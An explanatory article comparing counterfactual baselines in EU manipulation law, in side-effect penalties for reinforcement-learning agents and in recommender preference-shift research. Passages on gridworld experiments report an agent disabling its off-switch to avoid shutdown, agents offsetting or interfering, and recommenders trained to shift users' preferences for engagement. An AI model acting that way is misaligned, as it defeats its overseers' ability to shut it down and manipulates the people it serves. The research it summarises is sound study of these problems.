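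The directive avoids the problem in two other ways. Its annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to ask what the average consumer would have done. Courts and authorities can also require a trader to provide evidence for factual claims, and treat them as false if the trader can't.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive with a regulation. The proposal keeps the concepts of the average consumer and the decision he would not otherwise have taken, and it extends the idea of a vulnerable consumer to personal circumstances, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A judge or authority could order a business to disclose how an online practice works and how it affects consumers, according to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness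 Act* (2026). Such disclosure could help prove a practice's effect, because large online businesses often run experiments on their users. The proposal still has to go through the European Parliament and the Council.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act

The AI Act applies nearly the same formula to software. Article 5(1)(a) bans the supply or use of an AI system that uses subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques with the objective or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The technique must noticeably weaken people's ability to make an informed choice, and so cause them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Unlike consumer law, the Act also requires that the distorted behaviour cause significant harm to somebody or be reasonably likely to.

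Under the February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, these words require a "plausible" causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. The effects need only be likely, judging by the circumstances of the case, the existing science and what is known about the system's impact on people's behaviour in real life. The Commission takes this from consumer law, where an authority doesn't have to prove that any consumer behaved differently.

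That step is open to challenge. The directive covers practices that are "likely" to distort behaviour, but in Article 5(1)(a) "reasonably likely" applies to the harm, and the distortion must be the technique's objective or its effect. A company could argue that if nobody set out to distort behaviour, the authority must prove that a distortion occurred. The guidelines wouldn't settle the point, because they are non-binding and the Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

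Authorities should normally imagine an average individual in the group that the system affects. The Commission lets them look at specific individuals instead when that perspective is hard to apply, for example because the manipulation is closely tailored to each user. This is sensible, since a chatbot that says something different to everyone has no common message whose effect on an average person could be assessed. But authorities then need to know about a particular person, which the average consumer standard was meant to avoid.

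One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that its provider meant to encourage healthy habits, but which exploits some users' vulnerabilities. It gets them to exercise without rest or water, which they would not otherwise have done, and they suffer heart attacks or other serious harm. The provider's good intentions are no defence if it took no proper precautions. The Commission also recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it.

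If a user becomes depressed because of events in her private life, the Commission disregards that change if the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee it. This works like a baseline because it excludes some of what would have happened anyway. But foreseeability differs from causation. A provider might cause a harm it could not have foreseen, or foresee a decline that would have happened without its product. The Commission's approach makes sense for assigning blame, but it doesn't measure how much the system changed the user.

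The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Public reports up to early December 2026 describe no fine or formal decision under Article 5(1)(a). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They went to providers of general-purpose models and concerned safety, security, copyright and training data. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered a case that arose from incidents at AI laboratories.

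The manipulation ban may yet matter indirectly. Providers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation as a large-scale risk (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and the AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations. But no authority has yet shown publicly how it would establish that an AI system's technique caused a person's decision.

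Newer bans in the same article don't require regulators to work out what anyone would otherwise have decided. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that, for a general-purpose tool, regulators ask whether such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and whether the safeguards are adequate. They can test that by using the tool.

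### The three tests compared

| Test | Whose decision the court imagines | What it takes away | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue influence (Restatement, section 8.3) | The donor's own | The wrongdoer's influence | The challenger proves the case, but a presumption can oblige the beneficiary to produce evidence |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | An average consumer's, or that of an average member of a targeted group | The unfair practice | The authority or claimant shows a likely effect, and the trader may have to back up factual claims |
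| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | An average group member's, or a specific person's where that works better | The manipulative technique | On the Commission's reading, the authority shows a plausible link, and the provider's precautions count in its favour |

All three remove much less than "without the AI" suggests. The court imagines the carer without the bullying, the lender without the joint offer and the chatbot without the trick. For Maya, this would mean the same app with an honest ranking. If honest ranking would have taken her to 60, the technique accounts for 10 of her 70 points, although the feed added 25 compared with her friends' suggestions. The 10 points are a fair measure of the harm done by the company's misconduct, but we can learn little from them about the influence of feeds in general. Nobody can calculate them without first deciding which techniques count as misconduct.

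Whether a legal test considers the actual person or an average one matters most when the victim would have done the same thing anyway. The directive regulates how traders behave, so a salesman's lie is judged by how it would affect an average consumer. It can break the directive even if the buyer would have bought the car a week later without it. A will stands if the donor would have made it anyway, because the rule for wills protects what that person wanted.

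None of these tests suits a slow change in what someone wants, because each looks at a decision. The directive's idea of a decision is broad, and in 2021 the Commission took it to include continuing to scroll through a feed. But suppose a manipulative technique added Maya's 25 points at half a point a week for fifty weeks. In any one week it changed her pick in about one in 200 pairs of clips, which no authority would call an appreciable impairment. If the company removed the technique in the last week, she would still choose political clips about 70% of the time. Those choices now reflect what she wants, and she may be well informed about them.

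The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. An authority would still have to connect that dependence to behaviour or a decision that the technique distorted.

Courts come closest to examining the change in preferences itself in cases about wills. The Restatement's list of suspicious circumstances includes a change in the donor's attitude towards other people because of her relationship with the alleged wrongdoer. But the court uses that change only as evidence about the transfer she made. If the carer had turned the widow against her niece but the widow had never changed her will, the niece would have inherited everything and no court would have heard the case.

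## Penalties for side effects: starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Judges wait until a case reaches them to work out what someone would otherwise have done. The designers of an AI agent may have to decide this in advance, because the answer goes into the formula from which the agent learns.

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try out actions and come to repeat the ones that earn a higher numerical reward. The reward usually covers only the task. If it depends only on how quickly the agent crosses a room, the agent will walk through a vase on the shortest route. Designers could deduct points for broken vases, but they can't list everything an agent might damage. An impact measure deducts points for any change to the surroundings, and the designer sets the deduction so that only changes the task requires are worth making.

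Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the surroundings after the agent has acted, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, and $d$ measures how far apart the two states are. The designer sets the weight of the penalty, $\beta$, which has to be high enough that the agent won't break a vase to save a few seconds, and low enough that an agent whose task is to make an omelette will still break eggs. The penalty can't be calculated without a baseline state, because $d$ measures the distance from it.

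### The sushi belt and the vase belt

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the environment as it was before the agent first acted. It works well if only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, an example from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

Krakovna and colleagues used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, to test what an agent learns to do about such changes. One is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the customer eats it, and nothing can bring it back. When the penalty is measured from the starting state, the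 missing dish is a large change, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. The researchers call this interference.

A score of 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad one. With the starting state as the baseline, agents penalised using either of the two more sensitive measures of difference scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty made things worse. A cruder measure, based only on how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, did not cause interference. This was only because the agent could not return to the start whatever it did, so it received the maximum penalty in any case.

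The inaction baseline compares the present with how things would stand now if the agent had never acted. It removes the problem on the sushi belt, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails in a second gridworld, where the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken by now, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

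Most versions of the penalty with this baseline scored 0 on the vase belt, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. The exceptions were mainly versions that penalized only irreversible losses. A vase can be put back on the belt, so lifting it off incurred no penalty for the agent to offset.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, it compares what the agent did with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase safe on the floor, so an intact vase is no longer a deviation and the agent would gain nothing by putting it back. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, every version with a stepwise baseline did well on both belts.

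Turner and colleagues got matching results with a different penalty, based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. They changed only the baseline. The starting-state version interfered by stopping a pallet that was on its way to a person. The inaction version rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. The stepwise version behaved correctly in all five of their gridworlds.

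### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline has its own flaw in that it can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. A moment later the vase is still intact, in mid-air. By the time it hits the pavement, doing nothing at that step would also have led to a broken vase, so the comparison finds no difference and the agent is never penalized.

The remedy is to have the agent simulate two futures at the moment of the action, using a model of its surroundings. In one, it acts and then does nothing more. In the other, it does nothing from that moment on. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go. Researchers call these simulations inaction rollouts.

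Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an agent that will shut down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. Without look-ahead, the penalty for disabling the switch at once is only 1 in their worked example, because after one step of doing nothing the agent could still disable it on the next. If the comparison is with shutting down, the penalty is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. That is 250 at the value used in their experiments, 0.996. An agent without look-ahead disabled the switch, and one that looked nine steps ahead left it alone.

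Even with look-ahead, a stepwise baseline can give an agent no reason to undo a danger it has created. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. Suppose the vase is worth 10 points and the time taken to close the door loses the agent 1 point. With a stepwise baseline and look-ahead, the agent loses 10 points when it opens the door, because the vase will break if it does nothing afterwards. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default, so it loses nothing more by walking away, whereas closing the door brings its total loss to at least 11. Under the inaction baseline, it loses 10 points if it leaves the door open and 1 if it closes it.

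Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did earlier. Krakovna and colleagues therefore distinguish good offsetting from bad by asking whether the effect was part of the task. Undoing the rescue of the vase is bad because saving it was the purpose of the task on the belt, whereas the agent opened the door only to get to the shop and can close it again. In 2020 they recommended returning to a baseline of inaction from the start and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue.

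Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to that fix. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Some tasks have no end point. An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the problem of offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline that lets an agent close the door but not put back the vase.

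### Doing nothing as a standard

The inaction and stepwise baselines both compare the agent's actions with doing nothing, which isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a disaster for an agent driving on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed the same problem in 2018. If a car is on a winding road, the default outcome at every moment is a crash, so a stepwise penalty wouldn't penalize the driving agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

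In 2020 they replied that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe. If the default is bad, the agent didn't cause it. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't help with the car, where the agent has taken over the driving and would itself cause a crash. One alternative is to compare the agent with somebody else doing the job. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy proposed such a baseline in 2021 for agents that can hand over to a human at any time. It is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over.

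Chance causes a different difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where a person who walks in has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. They want to compare the agent with what would have happened that day with the same luck, but they admit that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues worry that comparing with one particular alternative makes every action look drastic in a chaotic world, where almost any action changes the details of everything that follows. They suggest comparing probabilities instead, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein.

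However, comparing probabilities can miss an agent's effects on individual days. Suppose an agent stops the person every time he is about to knock over the vase, and then breaks it itself on one in nine of the other days. The vase still breaks one time in ten, so the comparison shows no impact, though the agent decided the outcome on two days in ten. A trial of Maya's feed has the same limitation, because the average doesn't show whose tastes rose and whose fell.

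Recent work has not settled these questions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline, for much the same reasons as Turner and colleagues, but penalizes only harmful changes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures still suit only simple environments such as gridworlds, because the measures require observing the state of the environment, and advanced agents work in environments that nobody can fully observe.

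Penalties can still be useful when the possible damage is narrow and easy to identify. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the rate of harm among these "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain in safety came from helping less.

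It also matters who chooses the baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for agents' side effects under a contract that fixes beforehand what counts as doing nothing. This prevents the operator from seeing the charge first and then picking the default that makes it smallest. A video company that measured its feed against a rival app would be picking its default this way.

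### From vases to tastes

The same formula can apply to a person if $s$ stands for her preferences and $d$ for how much they differ from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues used a penalty of this general kind on a simulated recommender.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that researchers on side effects use the baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge performance. In principle, an impact penalty therefore only measures influence and doesn't require a system to serve the wants a person would have had under the baseline. In practice, this depends on the penalty's weight, $\beta$. If $\beta$ is small, Maya's feed may follow her preferences as they change, but if it is large enough, the feed scores best by keeping them at the baseline, whatever she now wants.

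Each baseline also involves an assumption about where good conditions come from, which Turner and colleagues spell out for the physical world. The starting state assumes that things were well arranged when the agent arrived. Inaction assumes that the processes already under way would have arranged them well. Stepwise inaction assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. For a person using an app, the starting state assumes that her wants were sound on the day she first opened it. Inaction assumes that her friends, school and newspapers would have shaped her wants well without it. Stepwise inaction assumes that she and the people around her respond sensibly to the app as she uses it. The malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh are a counterexample to the first two assumptions, because the wants they started with and the wants they would have kept were both poor guides to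 what they needed.

If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty encourages lock-in, which means holding a person to preferences she would otherwise have outgrown. Maya began the year at 30 and would have reached 45 through her friends' suggestions. A feed that loses points whenever she moves away from 30 can score higher by hiding her friends' political clips. This is the same kind of interference as in the hungry customer example, with Maya's friends in the customer's place.

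The inaction baseline accounts for the friends' influence, but it treats the path without the system as correct. Suppose the feed interests Maya in her city council, and she then goes to meetings, subscribes to a local paper and becomes more interested through her own efforts. The penalty still covers the whole difference, including the part that came from her. The feed could reduce its penalty by steering her away from the council again, just as the agent did by putting the vase back on the belt.

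A stepwise baseline removes that incentive because it treats the already influenced person as the new starting point, but it also removes any reason to repair damage. Suppose the app persuades Maya to join an online group, which changes none of her tastes that day but pulls her towards conspiracy clips over the following months. Without look-ahead, the app is never penalised for this, while with look-ahead it is penalised when she joins but has no reason afterwards to help her leave.

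Companion chatbots raise a problem similar to that of the car on the winding road. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot would be badly hurt if it suddenly went silent. The stepwise baseline compares each message with that silence, so a message that deepens her dependence a little may look kind.

### A preference that grows by itself

An example shows how far the three baselines diverge. Suppose a person's preference for opera has a strength of 1 and grows by 20% at each step on its own. In the first step only, a system adds 1 to it. Her preference is then 2.2, 2.64 and 3.17 over three steps, when it would have been 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 without the system. The last four columns of the table show the system's penalty at each step if it equals the size of the difference.

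| Step | With the system | Undisturbed | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise, no look-ahead | Stepwise, looking ahead to step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 1.44 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.73 | 2.17 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5.01 | 3.64 | 1.00 | 3.64 |

When the baseline is the starting state, even a system that does nothing is penalised 0.20, 0.44 and 0.73, because she grows fonder of opera without it. It can avoid the penalty only by lowering her preference by 0.2 at every step, which keeps that preference at 1.

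Under the inaction baseline, the gap widens from 1 to 1.44 although the system acted only once. The extra 0.44 comes from her own 20% growth applied to the larger amount. Stepwise inaction without look-ahead gives a penalty of 1 in the first step and none afterwards, because she then moves from 2.2 to 2.64, just as she would if the system did nothing.

With look-ahead, the stepwise penalty adds up the gaps that will open over all three steps and applies them at once. The total, 3.64, is the same as under inaction, but the two baselines treat a reversal differently. Suppose that in the second step the system subtracts 1.2, which puts her back on the undisturbed path. Under inaction, it avoids the two remaining penalties, which total 2.64. Under the stepwise baseline with look-ahead, it incurs a further penalty of 2.64, because doing nothing at that point would have left her liking for opera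 at 2.64 and then 3.17. Neither baseline takes account of whether she likes opera more because a good teacher introduced her to it or because somebody tricked her.

The amount that look-ahead charges also depends on how far ahead the system looks. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 formula covers the whole future, with later steps counting for less. Applied to this example, it gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,1.2^k = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-1.2\gamma}$$

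If each step counts half as much as the one before ($\gamma = 0.5$), the penalty is 1.25. At $\gamma = 0.8$ it is 5, and from about 0.83 upwards the sum grows without limit. A person's love of opera wouldn't keep growing by 20% a step forever, so a designer would also have to predict when it levels off. In the gridworlds, the researchers had a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing, but no such simulator exists for a person.

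Look-ahead usually assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without allowing for the landing. A therapy chatbot might raise a painful memory on Monday, planning to work through it on Tuesday, and this kind of look-ahead would penalize it for raising the memory without counting Tuesday's work. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent plans to do next. That would judge the chatbot more fairly, but it would make the penalty depend on the system's forecast of its own good behaviour.

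### What a vase lacks

With a vase, only the designer's purpose matters, so Krakovna and colleagues could sort good offsetting from bad by looking at the task. With a person, her own view of the change matters too. They propose rewarding every state in which the task remains complete. If the task is to give a pupil a taste for novels, a tutoring system would earn points for every day the taste lasts, so it would have an incentive to keep her from moving on to anything else. That would be lock-in to a taste the system itself created.

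Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, bring the person's view into the formalism. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, so they rule out only policies that violate meta-preferences, which are limits on how a system may change someone, rather than penalising every departure from a baseline. Under one such limit, reflective endorsement, the person judges the whole path at the end of the period by what she then wants, and a policy is acceptable only if her dissatisfaction stays below a set tolerance.

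In the opera example, this means asking her at step 3, when her preference is 3.17, what she thinks of the change. A penalty is perverse if it rewards the system for undoing a push she is glad of, and just as bad if it penalizes the system for undoing one she feels tricked by. But Lippke's worry about advertising applies here, because the system may also have shaped her opinion of the change. Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation.

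A person can also give her view beforehand, which may be safer. Somebody who signs up for piano lessons has asked for a change in her tastes and habits, and nobody would want to penalize the teacher for it. Asking beforehand works less well for tastes she can't yet imagine having.

Irreversibility also means something different for people. Several of the gridworld penalties assume that the worst side effects are those that close off states the agent could otherwise have reached. A child who learns to read can't go back to seeing print as mere shapes. A measure that only counted unreachable states would record this as a loss, though hardly anyone regrets learning to read.

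Preference change is also harder to measure. A camera can check where a vase stands without moving it, but Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form their preferences at the moment someone asks. If a system surveyed Maya every week about political video to keep its penalty accurate, the questions might make her more interested in politics.

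## A random recommender as the stand-in for no recommender

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues applied this kind of penalty to a recommender system. They had to infer people's preferences without asking them, and estimate what those preferences would otherwise have become. They were most worried about systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because there is more content for them or because people who have them click more. A system that plans ahead can score higher by moving people towards those tastes.

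Carroll and colleagues, in the slides for their conference talk, use the example of a scale from dry journalism to sensationalised news. In the example, the same group of users ends up at different points on the scale depending on which recommender they had.

### The all-seeing user and the random feed

The paper's ideal of natural change is an "omniscient" user with full control over how her preferences develop. She can access and process all the content, so nobody else's selection limits her. No such person exists to supply data, so Carroll and colleagues substituted a recommender that shows items at random, which they describe as an approximation to having no recommender at all. Items picked at random serve no goal, so they can't steer users towards profitable tastes, and they don't give a false impression of what else is available.

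Having no recommender is very different from knowing every title, and a random feed is not close to either. Netflix had about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025 (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*). Suppose 70 of them would suit a particular viewer. A viewer who knew every title would know all 70, but a random selection of 100 titles would include one of them on average.

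Unlike having no recommender, a random feed keeps the catalogue, the app and the time people spend on it. If four-fifths of the catalogue is celebrity gossip, about four-fifths of a typical random feed will be too. In the simulation, users had to pick an item from every list they saw and could never put the phone down. Carroll and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing. Maya ended her year 15 points higher with a random feed than with no phone, and a penalty measured from the random feed would count those 15 points as natural change.

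### Inferring preferences from clicks

A company's logs record the list of items each user saw, called a slate, and the item she picked. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x$. The item's value to her is $x^{\top}u_t$, which is high when the two point the same way. They assume that she chooses according to

$$\mathbb{P}(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto \mathbb{P}(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^{\top} u_t}$$

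Here $\mathbb{P}(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate made up of that kind of item, and $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks what she likes. If $\beta$ is zero, her tastes make no difference to her choices.

The method assumes this choice rule and trains a neural network on the logs to learn how preferences change. Given a user's past slates and choices, the network produces a probability distribution over her next preferences, and the choice rule turns this into a prediction of her next click. Training fits these predictions to the clicks people made, without any direct measurements of their preferences.

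To forecast the effect of a new recommender before anyone has used it, the researchers use the network to simulate the user. The new recommender supplies a slate, and the researchers draw a click from the predicted probabilities, add the slate and the click to the history, and repeat. They run the simulation many times to see the range of preferences the user may end up with. Earlier simulations of recommenders mostly specified by hand how tastes change, so learning this from logs was an advance.

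### Turning back time

Simulating a user's history from the beginning is harder, and Carroll and colleagues trained two more networks to do it. One infers her initial preferences from her later clicks. The other learns to reconstruct her actual history from that estimate, and can then simulate what it would have been with a different recommender.

For Maya, the first network might estimate from her clicks that she began the year at about 30. The second might then simulate a year of random clips and predict that she would end it at 40. That prediction would depend on the estimate of 30 and on how people with similar records had responded to other feeds.

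The method recovers a user's initial tastes but not the rest of her state of mind, such as what she expected the app to show her. In tests, its estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forward forecasts. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the approximate starting point and to having to predict behaviour under an unfamiliar recommender.

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, had already tried to separate people's own preferences from the effects of recommendations. They used a single snapshot of users' ratings, with no information about time, and had to make assumptions about how recommendations feed back into ratings. Their method therefore estimates what people like but can't show how their tastes would have developed.

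### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues did not try to define a bad preference change. They named some changes they were fairly willing to trust, called "safe shifts", and flagged anything far from them for investigation. They used two. One is no change from the user's initial preferences, which is the starting-state baseline and which they call very crude. The other is the change she would undergo with a random feed. They measure how far a recommender $\pi$ takes someone from a safe path with

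$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item Maya picked while using the recommender, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what she preferred by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what she would have preferred on the safe path. Suppose she picks a political clip that is worth 0.9 to her. If it would have been worth 0.2 to her after some time with the random feed, the clip adds 0.7 to the total.

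Unlike an ordinary distance, $D$ can be negative. If a clip is worth 0.5 to her now but would have been worth 0.6 on the safe path, it contributes −0.1 to $D$ and cancels part of a positive contribution from another clip.

The penalised objective is engagement minus a weighted $D$ for each safe path. Write $r(u)$ for the value of her chosen items judged by preferences $u$, with $u_0$ for her initial preferences and $u^{\text{rnd}}$ for those under the random feed. Then

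$$r(u^{\pi}) - \nu_1\left[r(u^{\pi}) - r(u_0)\right] - \nu_2\left[r(u^{\pi}) - r(u^{\text{rnd}})\right] = (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,r(u^{\pi}) + \nu_1 r(u_0) + \nu_2 r(u^{\text{rnd}})$$

The right-hand side contains only rewards, which the system earns by satisfying the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally, which amounts to setting both $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ to one third. They present this as a hedge against uncertainty about the value of a preference change.

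With this measure of distance, a penalty of any weight makes the system partly serve the wants a person would have had under the baseline. A designer who added the penalty only to discourage manipulation would also be deciding that part of Maya's feed should suit those hypothetical wants instead of her actual ones.

### What happened to the simulated users

In the simulation, each user's taste was a direction on a circle, from 0 to 360 degrees, and everyone started near 130 degrees. At each step, users moved towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from Bernheim and colleagues' economic theory of chosen preferences. Users expected future slates of recommendations to look like the most common items in the current slate.

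The researchers made users more predictable in two regions of the circle, with $\beta$ at 1 around 80 degrees and at 4 around 270. Under the choice rule, a user at 80 degrees is about 7 times as likely to pick an item that matches her taste as an equally common item of the opposite kind, and a user at 270 degrees is about 3,000 times as likely. Predictable users pick what they like more often and so engage more, which means a recommender gets the most engagement by moving people to 270 degrees.

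The logs consisted of 10,000 records of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training. The network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the exact rules for how those preferences changed. It also predicted well how the preferences of a thousand users would drift on a random feed.

The researchers then compared a myopic recommender, which considers only the next click, with one that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. They trained each with and without the penalty. Each score in the table is the total for a run, calculated using the users' true rules and averaged over 1,000 runs. The last column subtracts the third score from the first to give $D$ measured from the random feed.

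| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Shift from the random-feed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

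Without the penalty, reinforcement learning moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. Users liked the items they got there, but those items had negative value under the preferences users would have had with a random feed. The random feed also shifted preferences, but in the opposite direction, towards 80 degrees.

With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both safe paths. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. The recommended items also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

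The three values sum to 16.05 for the penalised system and 6.33 for the unpenalised one. The penalised system was trained to maximise this sum, so its higher score shows that a recommender can learn to satisfy the penalty, but it is little evidence of whether users were better off.

### When the true value is unknown

A company would not know exactly how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the network's estimates in place of the true preferences. Reinforcement learning without the penalty was then evaluated by the preferences users would have had with a random feed. Its estimated value was positive (2.05), but its true value was negative (−1.09).

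The estimate of engagement was also too low, at 5.58. The estimated shift from the random-feed path was therefore 3.53, about two-fifths of the true 8.58. For the penalised system the estimate was too high, at 1.54 against a true shift of 0.71. If a regulator used these estimates to enforce a limit of 3.6, the most manipulative system in the experiment would pass, even though its true shift was more than twice the limit.

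Carroll and colleagues rely on the ranking instead, because the penalised system beat the unpenalised one by either calculation. But that gap was very large. The estimates put two closer systems in the wrong order. Both were penalised, but one was trained directly on the simulated users and the other on the network's imitation of them. Their true totals were 16.05 and 15.52, and their estimated totals were 14.87 and 15.15. A company normally chooses between versions of its recommender that differ by a little, as these two did.

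With real users, an analyst would have the 2.05 but nothing to compare it with. She could still check predicted clicks against actual ones, and in the simulation a better choice rule did predict clicks better. But different preferences can produce the same clicks, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. If Maya picks the political clip in 70 of 100 even pairs, then under the choice rule that clip is worth 0.85 more to her than the other when $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.21 more when $\beta$ is 4. In the simulation, limiting the network to certain shapes of preference distribution was enough to get good estimates, but nobody knows which shapes are right for people.

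The logs also suited the method unusually well. Half of them came from a recommender that showed the random feed 80% of the time, so the network trained on plenty of data close to the baseline it had to predict. Carroll and colleagues chose this mix to represent a company that had already run a similar recommender. A platform that had always ranked its feed would have much less of this data.

### What a random feed does to people

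Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, give reasons to doubt that a random feed is neutral. They argue that models of changing tastes should start from effects that psychologists have measured. One is mere exposure, people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In an experiment they cite, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, and each extra viewing raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Curmei and colleagues model the effect as

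$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the person's preferences, $v_t$ is the item she sees, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the gap that each item closes. (Here $\pi$ stands for preferences, not for a recommender.) In their simulations a random feed pulls everyone towards the middle of the catalogue. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the value in the simulations, and a balanced catalogue, an opera lover whose taste has a strength of 1 would be at about 0.35 on average after ten random items. If Carroll and colleagues' penalty used this path as its baseline, it would count that loss as natural and mark down a recommender that kept her interest alive by showing her opera.

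*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) reports earlier findings that people tend to follow recommendations, even random ones. A random list on a trusted app may therefore have some of the authority of a selected list.

Curmei and colleagues also model hedonic adaptation, in which people return to a fixed level of liking whatever they see. If that were the only process at work, the long-run induced shift would be zero with any feed. A recommender's influence therefore depends on which psychological theory is true of its users. They criticise the 2022 simulation for adopting a theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommenders, but they did not test their own models on data from a working platform either.

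A random feed still has a practical advantage over an all-seeing user because a platform can run one. Two research teams can agree on what it is and check each other's results. That makes it a usable reference point, but not necessarily a "natural" one.

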